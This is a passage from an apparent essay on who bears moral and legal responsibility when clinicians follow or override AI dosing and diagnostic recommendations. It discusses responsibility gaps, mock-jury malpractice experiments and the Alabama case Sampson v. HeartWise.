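Clinicians can also take a course between forming an opinion from scratch and accepting the recommendation blindly. In the experiment with 228 critical care physicians, many reached a good treatment by adjusting a poor recommendation. A clinician who knows that the model lacks heart scans can check for one faster than they can work out the whole treatment afresh, but someone has to have told them about the gap.

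Some of the ignorance is also avoidable. Habli and colleagues describe many of the model's decisions as opaque even to its designers. But the AI Clinician's doses are based on counts of past patients, so its developers could look up how many patients in this state had received 0.30. The clinician would then know whether the comparison rested on a dozen patients or a thousand, though that number would not be a medical reason for the dose.

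Knowledge and control also come in degrees. If nobody meets the conditions fully, each person may still meet them well enough to deserve some blame. Habli and colleagues themselves want to include developers and safety engineers when assigning moral accountability, even though these engineers cannot specify everything the system should do or measure all its risks in advance. They also want safety checks to continue after a hospital starts using a system, and agreement beforehand on how much uncertainty and loss of control is acceptable.

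### Who deserves the blame

The traditional answer is that the clinician remains fully responsible. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues against assigning any of that responsibility to the machine. Clinicians have to apply general knowledge to a particular person, respond to that person's suffering, and recognize when a standard protocol does not fit. A program can calculate which dose is most likely to work, but it cannot justify giving that dose to this patient. As members of a profession, clinicians have also publicly committed themselves to the good of their patients.

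This is a convincing argument against blaming the program, but it does not show that the clinician alone is responsible, because the people who built and bought the program are moral agents too. The clinician's commitment to the patient is a good reason to expect them to explain the dose to the family, but not to blame them for a fault that only the developer could have found.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* also holds that a clinician who cannot decline a recommendation cannot sensibly be accountable for what follows. The freedom to decline has to be real, and a hospital can make overriding difficult even when the software allows it, for instance if an override takes extra staff time or another test. If the only person who can scan hearts has gone home, a clinician who doubts the 0.30 has less control, even though the software still permits an override.

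Another answer is that everyone who built, bought and used the system shares the responsibility. This fits the four versions well, since each party controlled something different. One worry is that each can point to the others until nobody feels responsible, but one party's blame does not reduce another's. If the developer skipped a test, a clinician who never looked at the patient is no less careless, and both may deserve severe criticism.

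*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* raises a different difficulty, which is that an opaque model may have determined the dose in a way no one can reconstruct. Medical teams have always shared responsibility, and this works because each member can explain what they contributed and others can question it.

That difference is real, but it covers only part of what people need to explain. Even if the developer cannot explain one particular dose, it can say which data it used, what it rewarded in training and which tests it ran. In the case of the weak heart, that information would be enough to find the fault.

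Some philosophers conclude instead that there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Mishra traces the discussion back to at least 2004, when Andreas Matthias raised the problem for neural networks. The argument is that if no one can predict or control what such a system will do, no one can fairly be blamed for it. On this view, neither the developer nor the hospital could foresee the dose of 0.30 for this patient, and the clinician could not see what was wrong with it.

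But a developer can foresee a risk without foreseeing a particular dose. If a brewery never checks its bottles and one explodes, we would blame it for the injury even though it could not have known which bottle would explode. Likewise, a developer that has not looked for patients for whom its model works badly can expect that there are some, and it is at least partly responsible for not knowing about this one.

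Mishra distinguishes between weak and strong gaps. In a weak gap, everyone followed the accepted standards, but the standards were out of date. If hospitals do not normally ask what information a model lacks, the death of the patient with the weak heart could be an example of a weak gap, and the remedy is a better standard. In a strong gap, everyone did what the best possible standards require and the patient still came to harm.

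A strong gap may not be a moral problem. Patients sometimes die from the known risks of the best available drug, and we do not usually insist that somebody must be to blame. Mishra notes that the philosopher Robert Sparrow does insist on this for acts of war, and that few people have asked whether medicine has a similar principle. Mishra argues that it would be backwards to accept worse results for patients to ensure that someone is responsible. He also mentions a proposal that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, whatever their causal role. A hospital's medical director might do this for a dosing model. The family would then have someone to answer them, though accepting responsibility would not make the director guilty of anything.

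The remaining position is a warning about who will get the blame, deserved or not. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and their media coverage. Her term "moral crumple zone" describes how people may assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over the system. As the ethnography organization EPIC explains, a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

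Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to medicine, though mainly to legal liability, in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They fear that clinicians will absorb blame as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. A clinician using a system that recommends insulin doses may not know that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make the clinician doubt a correct judgement. Clinicians who feel guilty after an accident can suffer depression or worse. They often cope by learning from what went wrong, which is difficult when nobody can tell them why the system recommended the dose.

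Their comparison with cars supports the warning but also shows its limits. In many Tesla collisions, according to Lawton and colleagues, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to do anything. An intensive care clinician usually has minutes, can examine the patient, and can correct a vasopressor dose after giving it. Clinicians also stop most grossly unsafe doses, at least in simulation, so blaming one who misses such a dose is not always just blaming the nearest person. The warning applies much better to the dose of 0.30.

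Lawton and colleagues would rather change the system's design. It could predict what would happen under each treatment option, instead of recommending one, and leave the clinician and the patient to discuss the options. For the patient in shock, the screen might show the expected blood pressure and chance of survival at doses of 0.15 and 0.30. This would give the clinician more information and a larger share of the decision to be responsible for. But the predictions would come from the same records, which lack heart scans, so they could be wrong for the same reason. Lawton and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't settle who is responsible for defective information.

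### What a disagreement requires of the clinician

If the model is, on average, at least as good as the clinician, perhaps a clinician who disagrees with it has a duty to defer. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) use a hypothetical treatment recommender to examine this and two other common answers in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*.

The patient is 75 and has a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease, and a history of bleeding from the gut. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinner. The doctor prefers to give none and watch the patient closely, partly because the patient is stable and worried about bleeding. The system has performed about as well as clinicians and has been in use for more than five years.

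Writers who favour deferring to the AI argue that a clinician ought to follow the more reliable source. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of superior accuracy are often inflated and that the doctor has evidence the system lacks, including how the patient looks and what they say. Many of the claims also come from diagnosis, where accuracy has a clearer meaning than in treatment. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* proposes a weaker duty, which seems right. If evidence shows that a tool reduces errors, a clinician needs a good reason not to consult it, but this duty does not extend to following its advice.

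Many guidelines emphasize the clinician's power to overrule the system. Clinicians need that power, but having it does not help them decide when to use it, and overruling can do harm too. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of the 2015 accident at the Alton Towers theme park, in which a person overruled a rollercoaster's computerized safety system and five people were seriously injured.

In a third proposal, Kempt and Nagel say the clinician should get a second doctor's opinion whenever an AI diagnosis differs from the clinician's own. The two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility. But this may take too long when treatment is urgent, and the second doctor may recommend a third option. The rule also leaves cases of agreement unchecked, even though the model and the clinician may both be wrong. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* cites an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that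 such "false confirmation" errors occur in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are.

When we don't know whether the clinician or the system is right, we have no good reason to ask for less justification from a clinician who follows the advice than from one who overrides it. Some writers would ask for a justification only from clinicians who depart from an accurate system, but Habli and colleagues say that a patient could reasonably want to know why the clinician followed a recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues add a duty to tell the patient about the diagnosis when the clinician and the system agree on it but not on the treatment.

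They do not want a standard protocol for disagreements, because disagreements have different sources. That leaves the clinician with little guidance, but the source of a disagreement suggests what to do. If the model and the clinician have different evidence, the clinician should check the missing fact, for instance by scanning the heart. If they have the same evidence but weigh it differently, it matters which of them has weighed such evidence better in the past.

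Disagreements about values need a different response. A higher vasopressor dose might improve the chance of survival while raising the risk of losing fingers. The AI Clinician's reward counted only survival, so it gave no weight to the loss of fingers. However accurate such a model is, its recommendation can't establish whether the patient would accept that risk. The clinician has to ask the patient, or the family if the patient can't answer, which is common in shock.

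The clinician can sometimes compromise. The doctor in Pozzi and colleagues' example might give a short course of blood thinner, and the clinician with the patient in shock might try 0.20 and watch the monitor. Trying a dose and watching the response is often sensible with vasopressors, because they act within minutes. But the monitor shows only blood pressure, not whether the patient will survive, and a dose halfway between the right one and the wrong one may still do half the harm of the wrong one.

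### A hundred disagreements

One could try to calculate how far a clinician should give way. Mishra considers Bayes' rule, using diagnosis as the example. Let $P(D)$ be the clinician's own estimate of the probability that the patient has a disease, and let $+$ mean that the model reports it. The clinician's new estimate is

$$P(D\mid +)=\frac{P(+\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(+\mid D)\,P(D)+P(+\mid \text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D)}$$

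If the clinician initially puts the chance that the patient is sick at 30%, and the model is right for 75% of both sick and healthy patients, a positive result raises the estimate to about 56%. Mishra objects that the formula leaves out the clinician's own reliability. A clinician who is right 90% of the time would revise the same initial estimate by the same amount as one who is right 70% of the time.

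He also points out that knowing the overall accuracy of both the clinician and the model does not settle the matter. We need to know how often each has been right when they disagreed. Suppose two hospitals each review 1,000 decisions between two possible doses, one of which was correct.

| | Both right | Only the model right | Only the clinician right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 810 | 60 | 40 | 90 |
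| Hospital B | 850 | 20 | 0 | 130 |

In both hospitals the model is right 87% of the time and the clinicians 85%. Clinicians in Hospital B should always defer to the model, because it was right in every disagreement. In Hospital A, deferring would be wrong in 40 out of 100 disagreements. Neither hospital would find the decisions that both the model and the clinicians got wrong if it reviewed only disagreements.

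This example assumes that every wrong dose in Hospital A's 100 disagreements does the same amount of harm. If the clinicians always follow the model, they harm 40 patients. If they always keep to their own dose, they harm 60. If they instead review each suggestion and reject 25 of the 40 bad ones and 15 of the 60 good ones, they harm 30 patients, 15 by accepting bad suggestions and 15 by rejecting good ones.

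Review saves 10 patients here because the clinicians stopped 25 bad suggestions and rejected only 15 good ones. In general, if there are $B$ bad suggestions, and clinicians stop $s$ of them and reject $r$ good ones, then

$$\text{patients harmed}=(B-s)+r$$

This is lower than $B$, the number harmed by always following the model, only if $s$ is greater than $r$.

The same clinicians could do more harm than good by reviewing a better model's suggestions. They stop 62.5% of bad suggestions and reject 25% of good ones. If the model were right in 84 of 100 disagreements, they would stop 10 of the 16 bad suggestions but reject 21 of the 84 good ones. Including the 6 bad suggestions they followed, their decisions would harm 27 patients, compared with 16 if they followed every suggestion. At these rates, review helps only if the model is right in fewer than about 71 of 100 disagreements.

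A clinician at the bedside would not notice the difference between these two models. With either, the clinician sometimes disagrees with the recommendation, uses the same judgement and sees some patients die. Whether that judgement protects patients depends on the model's record of errors, which the clinician does not have.

Counting patients ignores the fact that some errors are much worse than others. With the better model, review would still be worthwhile if following a bad suggestion did more than 2.1 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That may well be true of extreme doses, but it is less likely for a choice between 0.15 and 0.30. Finding out would again require a record of the errors' effects.

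For dosing, such a record is hard to compile, because no later scan shows who was right. Specialists could judge disputed cases without knowing which dose was the model's, although they may share the clinicians' mistakes. A trial that randomly assigned disputed cases to the model's dose or the clinician's would give better evidence, provided that both doses were within accepted practice. Such a trial would need many disagreements, and these can be rare. Doctors in the Chinese insulin trial almost never departed from the recommendations. A hospital or developer could collect enough cases over time, but a single clinician could not.

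### Blame when nobody has examined the model

Suppose the patient with the weak heart was not scanned, the clinician gives 0.30, and the patient dies. A colleague says the clinician should have relied on their own judgement. If the clinician had given 0.15 to a patient with a sound heart who then died, the same colleague might have said the clinician should have trusted the model. Without an error record, both criticisms rest on hindsight. The clinician had no good way to decide how far to trust the model, so it is unfair to blame them for getting that wrong.

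This kind of blame therefore requires examination, and the clinician must have received the record, in a form that a busy person can use, before choosing the dose. Mishra makes a similar point about training. A physician who has learned how to weigh a model's advice and ignores it is clearly culpable, but the case is much less clear for a physician without that training.

He illustrates this with a physician who hastily assumes that people may always keep their own opinion when an equal disagrees. The physician overrides a diagnostic model of equal ability, and the patient is harmed. The assumption looks careless, but some philosophers who have studied disagreement for years defend it, partly because it seems intuitively right. Mishra leaves the puzzle open. If the experts have not settled the question, it seems harsh to blame a physician much for answering it without training.

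Other kinds of blame do not depend on an error record. A clinician fails at ordinary medical work by never looking at the patient, by overlooking a scan in the notes after being warned that the model does not use scans, or by giving a dose that any specialist would recognize as dangerous. A clinician can also be at fault for using a model at all if they knew that nobody had tested it and were free not to use it. But most clinicians will reasonably take a system's presence on the ward as a sign that somebody has checked it.

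The developer and the hospital cannot use the missing record as an excuse in the same way, because it was their job to obtain it. Failing to obtain it is a benighting act of the kind Mishra describes. A small hospital may lack the staff to audit a model, but it can ask the developer for the results and decline to install the model without them.

One might object that this is too demanding, since doctors often take advice from colleagues whose errors nobody has counted, and we still blame them for following bad advice. But a doctor can ask a colleague whether they have seen the heart scan and get an answer. A colleague's blind spot also affects only the patients they advise on, whereas a model has the same blind spot in every hospital that uses it.

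Examining the model can also increase the clinician's responsibility. Suppose the developer publishes a record showing that the model was right in 95 of 100 disagreements about vasopressors, and that nearly all its errors concerned patients with weak hearts. A clinician who overrides the model out of habit, or accepts the recommended dose of 0.30 without checking whether the patient has a weak heart, then has much less of an excuse.

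## Mock-jury experiments on clinicians who disagree with AI

In the United States, jurors with no medical training often decide whether a clinician was careless. They hear a case only if a patient came to harm, so they would see only two of the four versions of the disputed dose, those in which the clinician followed bad advice or overrode good advice. Researchers have studied how lay people judge such cases by asking them to read an invented malpractice claim and assess the clinician. Participants have generally been harder on clinicians who rejected the AI's advice.

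### A chemotherapy dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the experiment closest to treatment advice. Its participants were American adults, recruited in March 2020 to match the population in age, race and sex. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system, with all the necessary regulatory approvals, to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient.

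Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability.

| AI's advice | Physician's response | Dose given | Participants | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | Standard | 401 | 5.77 |
| Standard | Rejected | Non-standard | 311 | 3.87 |
| Non-standard | Accepted | Non-standard | 360 | 5.09 |
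| Non-standard | Rejected | Standard | 284 | 4.55 |

Physicians who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for the non-standard dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the non-standard one raised the score by only 0.68 points, so participants gave nearly twice as much weight to following the AI as to following ordinary practice.

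In the experiment, mock jurors judged physicians who ignored unusual AI advice and gave the standard dose slightly more harshly than those who gave the unusual dose. Legal scholars had expected ignoring such advice to be safer, because malpractice law favours standard care.

The design has a weakness that matters for the disputed dose, which is that participants knew the patient had come to harm. When the physician had rejected the AI's advice, participants could easily infer that the AI had been right. Tobia and colleagues describe these physicians as having rejected correct advice. The low ratings may therefore reflect hindsight as much as a belief that physicians ought to follow AI. The harm doesn't show that the AI was right, since a very ill patient might have done badly on either dose.

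The researchers also excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished the survey because they failed questions about the story. If the four groups started out equal in size, these checks removed about 22% of the people in the first row of the table and 45% of those in the last. Uneven losses can undo the benefit of random assignment, though Tobia and colleagues report that the results held when they included everyone.

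### The same case in 2023

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023 and 2024. They tested whether American opinion had changed and whether the pattern held in Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Their analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from four German university hospitals. Lay participants imagined themselves as jurors, while the physicians imagined themselves as expert witnesses.

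| AI's advice and physician's response | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, but the differences it reports between the groups fit 6.07.)

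Tacconelli and colleagues present the American result as a successful replication. The four ratings are in the same order, but the effect is much smaller. Among physicians who gave the same dose, those who followed the AI were now rated 0.42 points more favorably than those who did not, about a third of the 2020 difference. The difference between accepting and rejecting non-standard advice was no longer statistically significant. The wording of the question had changed somewhat, so a change in public opinion may not explain the whole drop. Still, using the 2020 experiment to estimate how much American jurors now punish disagreement with AI will probably give too high a figure.

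German adults cared less about whether the physician had followed the AI and more about whether the dose was standard. German physicians were more lenient than either lay group, and they found it just as reasonable to accept non-standard advice as standard advice. This is rather surprising, since doctors might be expected to be the most attached to ordinary practice. But each group had only about 60 physicians, all volunteers from academic hospitals, and they may have known less about this kind of case than court-appointed experts.

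In all three groups, the physician who rejected standard advice got the lowest average rating. That physician departed from both the AI's advice and ordinary practice, so the low rating does not show that disagreeing with an AI is dangerous in itself.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

The other mock-jury experiments concern diagnostic AI. In NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) used two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the participants were 1,334 American adults who spoke English as their primary language.

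In one version of each case, the AI flagged the abnormality but the radiologist reported nothing. Participants sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. In the comparison versions, either the AI also missed the abnormality or the radiologist worked without AI. Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality too. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

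A hospital that installs such a system may therefore increase its radiologists' legal risk when they wrongly disagree with the system. Tobia and colleagues could not test this because every physician in their experiment received AI advice.

Bernstein's team also told some participants how often the AI was wrong. They used two measures. The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's flags that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its all-clears that are wrong. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, 40 of which show bleeding. It flags 36 of those 40 and also 48 of the 960 scans without bleeding. Then

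$$\text{false discovery rate}=\frac{48}{48+36}\approx 57\%,\qquad \text{false omission rate}=\frac{4}{4+912}\approx 0.4\%$$

A juror who hears only that the AI caught the bleed may think the radiologist ignored a reliable warning. The AI's false discovery rate shows that most of its flags are false alarms. The false omission rate can help a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed, because if the AI rarely misses bleeds, this one was probably hard to see.

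AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that disclosing the error rates reduced blame. Brian Sheppard, a law professor on the research team, told the American Journal of Managed Care (AJMC, 2026) that such simple figures can have "a big influence" on jurors. The finding fits the claim in *Docs' AI risk* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public tends to assume AI is never wrong, since jurors who already expected frequent false alarms would have learned little from the figure.

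An error rate gives jurors a fairer idea of what the radiologist knew at the time, but it does not settle whether the radiologist was careful. In the example, a flag still means a 43% chance of bleeding, which is an excellent reason to look again. Someone also has to have measured the error rate. A clinician sued over a dose would have more trouble using this defence, because a dosing model's errors are much harder to count.

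### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026 the same group published another experiment in Nature Health, again using the brain-bleed case. As AJMC (2026) describes it, a 50-year-old came to the emergency department with signs of a stroke. The doctors wanted to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, so they first ordered a scan to rule out a bleed. The radiologist missed the bleed, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage.

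Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports results from 282 participants. In one version of the case, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it as abnormal. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. In both, the radiologist found no bleeding. Nearly 75% of participants said the radiologist who read the scan once had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

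If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for that 22-point difference would run from about 11 to 33 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The researchers did not investigate why it occurred. Participants may have seen the second reading as a sign of diligence, or they may have thought that a bleed missed twice must have been hard to see.

A dosing system could similarly have the clinician record a dose before seeing the recommendation, then confirm or change the dose, as the doctors did in the sepsis simulation at Imperial College London. The record would show that the clinician had formed an independent opinion, but it could also count against the clinician. Suppose the clinician treating the patient with the weak heart first enters 0.15, changes it to 0.30 on the model's advice, and the patient dies. The family's lawyer could point out that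 the clinician had chosen the right dose and abandoned it. Bernstein's group tested only a radiologist who kept to the first reading, so the experiment does not show how jurors would treat a clinician who switched to the AI's recommendation.

### Following advice that seems wrong

If jurors punish clinicians for disagreeing with AI, a clinician may follow advice they believe is wrong because overriding it seems legally riskier. This defensive deference resembles ordering unnecessary tests for fear of a lawsuit. Unlike automation bias, it affects clinicians who have noticed the problem with the advice.

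Tobia and colleagues distinguish two parts of a physician's legal risk, the chance that the treatment does harm and the chance of being found liable if it does. A clinician who cared only about legal risk would follow the advice whenever

$$p_{\text{AI}}\times b_{\text{follow}} < p_{\text{own}}\times b_{\text{override}}$$

where $p_{\text{AI}}$ and $p_{\text{own}}$ are the chances of harm from the model's dose and the clinician's own dose, and $b_{\text{follow}}$ and $b_{\text{override}}$ are the chances of losing a lawsuit if harm follows.

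Suppose a clinician thinks the model's dose would harm 4% of patients and their own dose would harm 3%. Suppose also that every harmed patient sues, and that juries find against 40% of clinicians who followed the model's advice and 60% of those who overrode it. Among 1,000 patients, following the advice would harm 40 and lead to 16 lost lawsuits, while overriding it would harm 30 and lead to 18. Following the advice would therefore lead to two fewer lost lawsuits but harm ten more patients.

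These numbers are invented, and few clinicians think only about lawsuits. The same clinician would have both a medical and a legal reason to override the model if its dose seemed twice as dangerous as their own. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both chemotherapy experiments, says in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still not follow it, because they could prevent harm.

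There is some evidence that clinicians feel this pressure. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of the 65 radiologists surveyed worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of psychiatric care, were also wary of the legal risk of departing from the AI's recommendations. But one of the psychiatrists expected that a doctor would also be at fault for simply trusting the machine. Richard Anderson, who heads a large American malpractice insurer, warns in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that following AI advice that departs from the standard of care can put a physician in legal jeopardy.

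Fear of being sued can therefore push a clinician toward following the AI's advice or toward rejecting it, but neither the survey nor the interviews measured what clinicians actually did. The simulations of dosing advice could not show whether doctors defer to AI to protect themselves from lawsuits, because no real patient could sue the participants. Those experiments may therefore overstate how readily clinicians would refuse a dangerous dose on a ward where they fear a lawsuit.

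Grayson Baird, a member of Bernstein's group, told Penn State that the serious consequences of disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from doing so, and that patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests. Deferring to a dosing model could do patients more harm, because a radiologist who defers to a false alarm usually orders another scan, while a clinician who defers to a bad dose gives the patient the drug. The hospital might then count the accepted dose as a sign that its clinicians trust the model.

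In a 2025 JAMA Health Forum article, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a co-author argue that AI meant to assist physicians can increase their burden. They warn that the strain could lead to burnout and more medical errors unless health systems and lawmakers act. Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, calls the burden "immense, almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Patil told Medical Economics that AI shifts liability onto physicians, "forcing them to flawlessly interpret technology even its creators can't fully explain."

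The mock-jury results support only part of this argument, which is about what society expects of physicians and does not rest on measurements of their workload. Participants did not demand perfection, since nearly all the average ratings in the chemotherapy experiments were above the midpoint of the scale even though the patient had been harmed. But physicians do face a difficulty, because nobody judges every recommendation correctly and a jury sees only the cases that went wrong. The error-rate experiment suggests that hospitals and developers could reduce this difficulty by giving clinicians, and later the court, the model's error rates.

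### Would a real jury decide the same way?

Hardly any verdicts exist to compare with these experiments. Anderson told KevinMD that he had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits so far. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, though lawyers on both sides consider a jury's likely decision when they negotiate.

A real trial differs from an online survey in ways that could change the result. Jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, while participants in the chemotherapy experiments read a short written scenario. An oncologist would have commented on a dose five times the standard one. The German physicians' ratings suggest that doctors may judge a colleague more leniently than lay people do, but in an American trial each side picks its own experts.

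Jurors also discuss the case, which could correct individual biases or magnify them. If twelve jurors voted independently at the rates in the double-reading experiment, a majority would initially side against the radiologist about 95% of the time after one reading and 47% of the time after two. The gap between one and two readings would then be about twice as large for juries as for individual jurors, unless discussion changed enough minds.

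The largest difference between this experiment and a lawsuit involving a sepsis model is the need to prove what caused the harm. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to assume that the physician's decision had made the patient worse, and asked them to judge only whether it was reasonable. The family of a patient who died of septic shock would have to prove that the decision caused the harm. Many such patients die whatever dose they receive, so the family might lose even if the jury thought the clinician had been careless.

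The chemotherapy experiments also had a standard dose for comparison, whereas an intensive care doctor might defend either 0.15 or 0.30 micrograms of vasopressor. Without an agreed dose, jurors might give the model's number more weight because it is the only precise one in the case. Expert witnesses could also persuade them that both doses were acceptable. No mock jury has judged a clinician who compromised on 0.20, although clinicians often adjust recommendations in this way.

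Participants in the chemotherapy experiments also had good reason to trust the AI. The hospital used it routinely in both experiments, and it had regulatory approval in the 2020 version. Nobody has tested how jurors would judge a clinician who overrode a reinforcement learning model that scored well on old records but had never been through a trial. If error rates can reduce blame, evidence that nobody had examined the model might too. Participants in the chemotherapy experiments rated only the physician, so the results do not show how much they would have blamed the hospital or the developer.

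## Sampson v. HeartWise and American proposals on who should pay

The mock jurors judged only the clinician, but a family can also sue the clinic and the company behind the software. Joshua Sampson's widow sued both in Alabama. He had died at 29, less than three weeks after a clinic told him his heart tests were normal. The state's Supreme Court ruled on her claims in May 2023, before any trial. Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* contains the full opinion.

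The software compared test results with protocols that a doctor had developed, then labelled each result normal or abnormal. It was not a reinforcement learning agent and did not recommend treatments, but the case is still useful because the court had to decide which mistakes were the doctors' and which were the developer's.

### A normal report

Sampson's father had died of a congenital heart defect in December 2014, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended a HeartWise clinic. The local one belonged to Isaac Health, owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. They used a screening program licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company.

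In August 2015 the clinic's staff gave Sampson the full set of tests and sent the measurements to Texas. HeartWise employees entered them into the software, which produced a report for the doctor and the patient. No independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic.

The report listed the measurements of Sampson's left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, as within the normal range. It also listed his EKG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as normal, but that result was Saylor's own reading. Saylor reviewed the report, and in September a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson. His mother testified that the nurse practitioner told him, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health and needed to lose weight, exercise and give up tobacco.

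On 5 October he collapsed while working on a construction project at home and died the same day. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital condition in which the heart muscle is too thick. It had caused a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images of Sampson's heart before he died. The clinic's technician took measurements from the images, and Saylor believed that the images never went to HeartWise. The software therefore classified a few measurements, and people relied on its report without an interpretation of the images. Sampson's mother said that she and her son believed the tests would either find a heart condition or rule one out.

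### The claims and the rulings

Alabama law allows a single claim for a wrongful death, and the only damages are punitive, meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the family. Sampson's widow based her claim on negligence and fraud, alleging that false advertising had led her husband to the clinic. The trial court granted every defendant summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial. The state Supreme Court reversed about half of that ruling.

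| Claim | Supreme Court's ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the two doctors and, through them, the clinic | Revived | The doctors and the clinic had never asked the trial court to dismiss it |
| Fraud by the clinic | Dismissed | Sampson had already come for his appointment when he saw the advertising there, and no evidence showed that he would otherwise have left |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | A reasonable person could conclude that HeartWise's website helped persuade him to go |
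| Negligence by HeartWise | Dismissed | His widow alleged mistakes in medical care and had no evidence of mistakes in HeartWise's own work |

The revived claims went back to the trial court. The Supreme Court did not find that the doctors had been careless. It also did not decide whether HeartWise's advertising was false or had caused the death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court.

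Three of the nine justices dissented in part. Two thought the widow could no longer revive the negligence claim against the doctors because she had not first asked the trial court to correct its error. The third, Justice Cook, saw no real evidence that Sampson had relied on the website. On a form that asked how he had heard of the clinic, Sampson had answered "Sister" and left the internet box empty.

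### Whether the licence protected the developer

The Axios article *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This account omits the revived fraud claim and gives only part of the court's reasoning on negligence.

The licence did contain such a clause, clause 2.4, under which the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care." HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders, interprets and acts on. Sampson's widow replied that the company knew doctors would rely on its reports, so it could foresee that a mistake in one might injure a patient. She cited an earlier Alabama case in which a motel vending machine electrocuted a child. The court held that the machine's distributor could owe a duty to people outside its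 contract with the motel.

The court used the licence to work out which tasks were HeartWise's. The company had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. The court agreed that a material mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and said HeartWise would be responsible if it entered the data wrongly or its software had inaccurate protocols. But the complaint alleged neither. It alleged that HeartWise misread the EKG and the ultrasound, failed to diagnose the disease and failed to refer Sampson to a cardiologist. Reading the tests, diagnosing the disease and making the referral were the doctors' tasks.

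The widow also lacked evidence against the software. Her cardiologist, Joseph Salloum, testified that the program was meant for people in their 50s and that the clinic should never have used it for a 29-year-old. He said twice that he was not criticizing HeartWise. On appeal she argued that the company had designed an inadequate set of tests, but her complaint had not alleged negligent design and her experts had not testified to it. The court's last reason was specific to Alabama, where claims about medical care fall under the state's malpractice statute. Both sides agreed that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

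The licence therefore helped HeartWise, but the court did not hold that a doctor's final decision excuses a developer from getting its software right. A family with evidence of a faulty protocol might have had a much stronger case, at least in Alabama, where the ruling is binding.

Such evidence is hard to get if nobody has examined the software. For a dosing model, an expert would need the training data, the reward and the version in use at the time of treatment, and the developer usually holds most of these. A court can order the developer to hand them over, but the family has to know what to ask for and pay someone to study it. *AI liability*, an opinion article for hospital managers in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that nobody can determine what caused the harm without a record of which version ran and what it recommended.

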